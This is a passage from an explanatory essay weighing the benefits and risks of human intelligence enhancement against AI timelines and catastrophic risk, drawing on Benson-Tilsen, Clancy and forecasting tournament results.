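Benson-Tilsen also argues that speeding up enhancement would help even if it probably still arrives too late. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone builds an AI that decides humanity's future. The chance that nobody has done so is 21% after 30 years and 13% after 40, so having enhanced people's help after 30 years instead of 40 would matter in about 9% of cases. If the yearly chance were 15%, it would matter in fewer than 1%. The same reasoning reduces the expected harm from more capable attackers, because they would also have to grow up first.

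Forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament did so. This strengthens the critics' case on embryo selection. It would matter less if the enhancement were a drug that worked on adults, or if governments agreed to a long pause in AI development.

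### Intelligence and strategic sense

Another commenter doubted that enhancement would help even if it came in time. An estimated 11 million people have IQs above 145, and the commenter observed that almost none of them were trying to reduce the danger from AI. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would create more and harder problems without making humanity any better at strategy.

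Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking about this question. He guessed that enhancement would remain very valuable, but that it would also be important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise enhanced children in a sensible community. Another commenter pointed out that there is no equivalent of the IQ test for wisdom, so enhancement is more likely to target IQ.

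The commenter's observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 2,000 people in the world work on the dangers of AI and that half of them have IQs above 145. Fewer than one in 10,000 people with IQs that high would be doing this work, but they would still be about 700 times as likely to do it as everyone else. So high intelligence could still be strongly linked to working on these dangers even if "almost none" of the people who have it do so. But people who work on a problem don't necessarily judge it well, and Benson-Tilsen himself observes that people keep joining the race to build powerful AI despite many warnings.

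If intelligence does little to improve strategic judgment, attackers would also gain less from it. A more intelligent Kaczynski might have built better bombs and still not realized that bombs would never bring down industrial society.

### Deciding when the probabilities are guesses

Clancy has made the most detailed attempt to weigh such benefits and risks. He asks whether faster science is worth it if it brings forward a period in which many people can engineer viruses. Leaving extinction aside, he finds that faster science is worth it unless the new danger would kill more than about 0.13 to 0.15% of people a year. The tournament's forecasts implied lower annual death rates, 0.04% from experts and 0.002% from superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

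If extinction is possible, whether faster science is a mistake depends on the value of the future, which Clancy measures in years of the present world population's wellbeing. The last column shows how valuable the future would have to be for faster science to be a mistake. The range reflects two ways of modelling health.

| Forecasters | Yearly risk of extinction | Value of the future at which faster science stops being worth it |
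|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years |

Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, so slowing science would no longer help. If they haven't happened, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk overall. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

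Clancy trusted the superforecasters partly because they had a better record elsewhere. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. If we thought each group equally likely to be right, Clancy's 6% would become about 12%.

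Even 6% may be too much to ignore. If an extra year of danger carried the experts' risk in 6% of cases and no risk in the rest, the average risk would be about 1 in 73,000, almost nine times the superforecasters' figure. Clancy acknowledges that large losses in a few cases could outweigh gains in all the others.

Yet multiplying guessed probabilities by enormous stakes can justify almost anything. Clancy points out that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of humans spreading through the galaxy could be worth more than a million years of the present population's lives. With stakes that high, the slightest suspicion that enhancement changes extinction risk would be a reason to ban it or to hurry it, depending on the direction of the change.

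When an error may be irreversible, it can be better to learn more before acting. Suppose that enhancement is equally likely to raise existential risk by one percentage point or to lower it by one. Going ahead now would leave the expected risk unchanged. If ten years of research could show which effect enhancement would have, and the delay itself added 0.1 points, waiting would lower the expected risk by 0.4 points, because people would go ahead only if enhancement lowered the risk. If the research could never give an answer, waiting would only add 0.1 points.

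The right amount of caution also depends on the method of enhancement. If embryo selection began to look dangerous, a country could stop offering it after a few thousand births. A cheap drug that millions already took would be harder to withdraw, and no government could make scientists forget a discovery. Some protective measures, such as cleaner indoor air and compulsory screening of DNA orders, are worthwhile whichever forecasters are right. They would reduce the danger from more capable attackers and would still be useful if nobody were ever enhanced.
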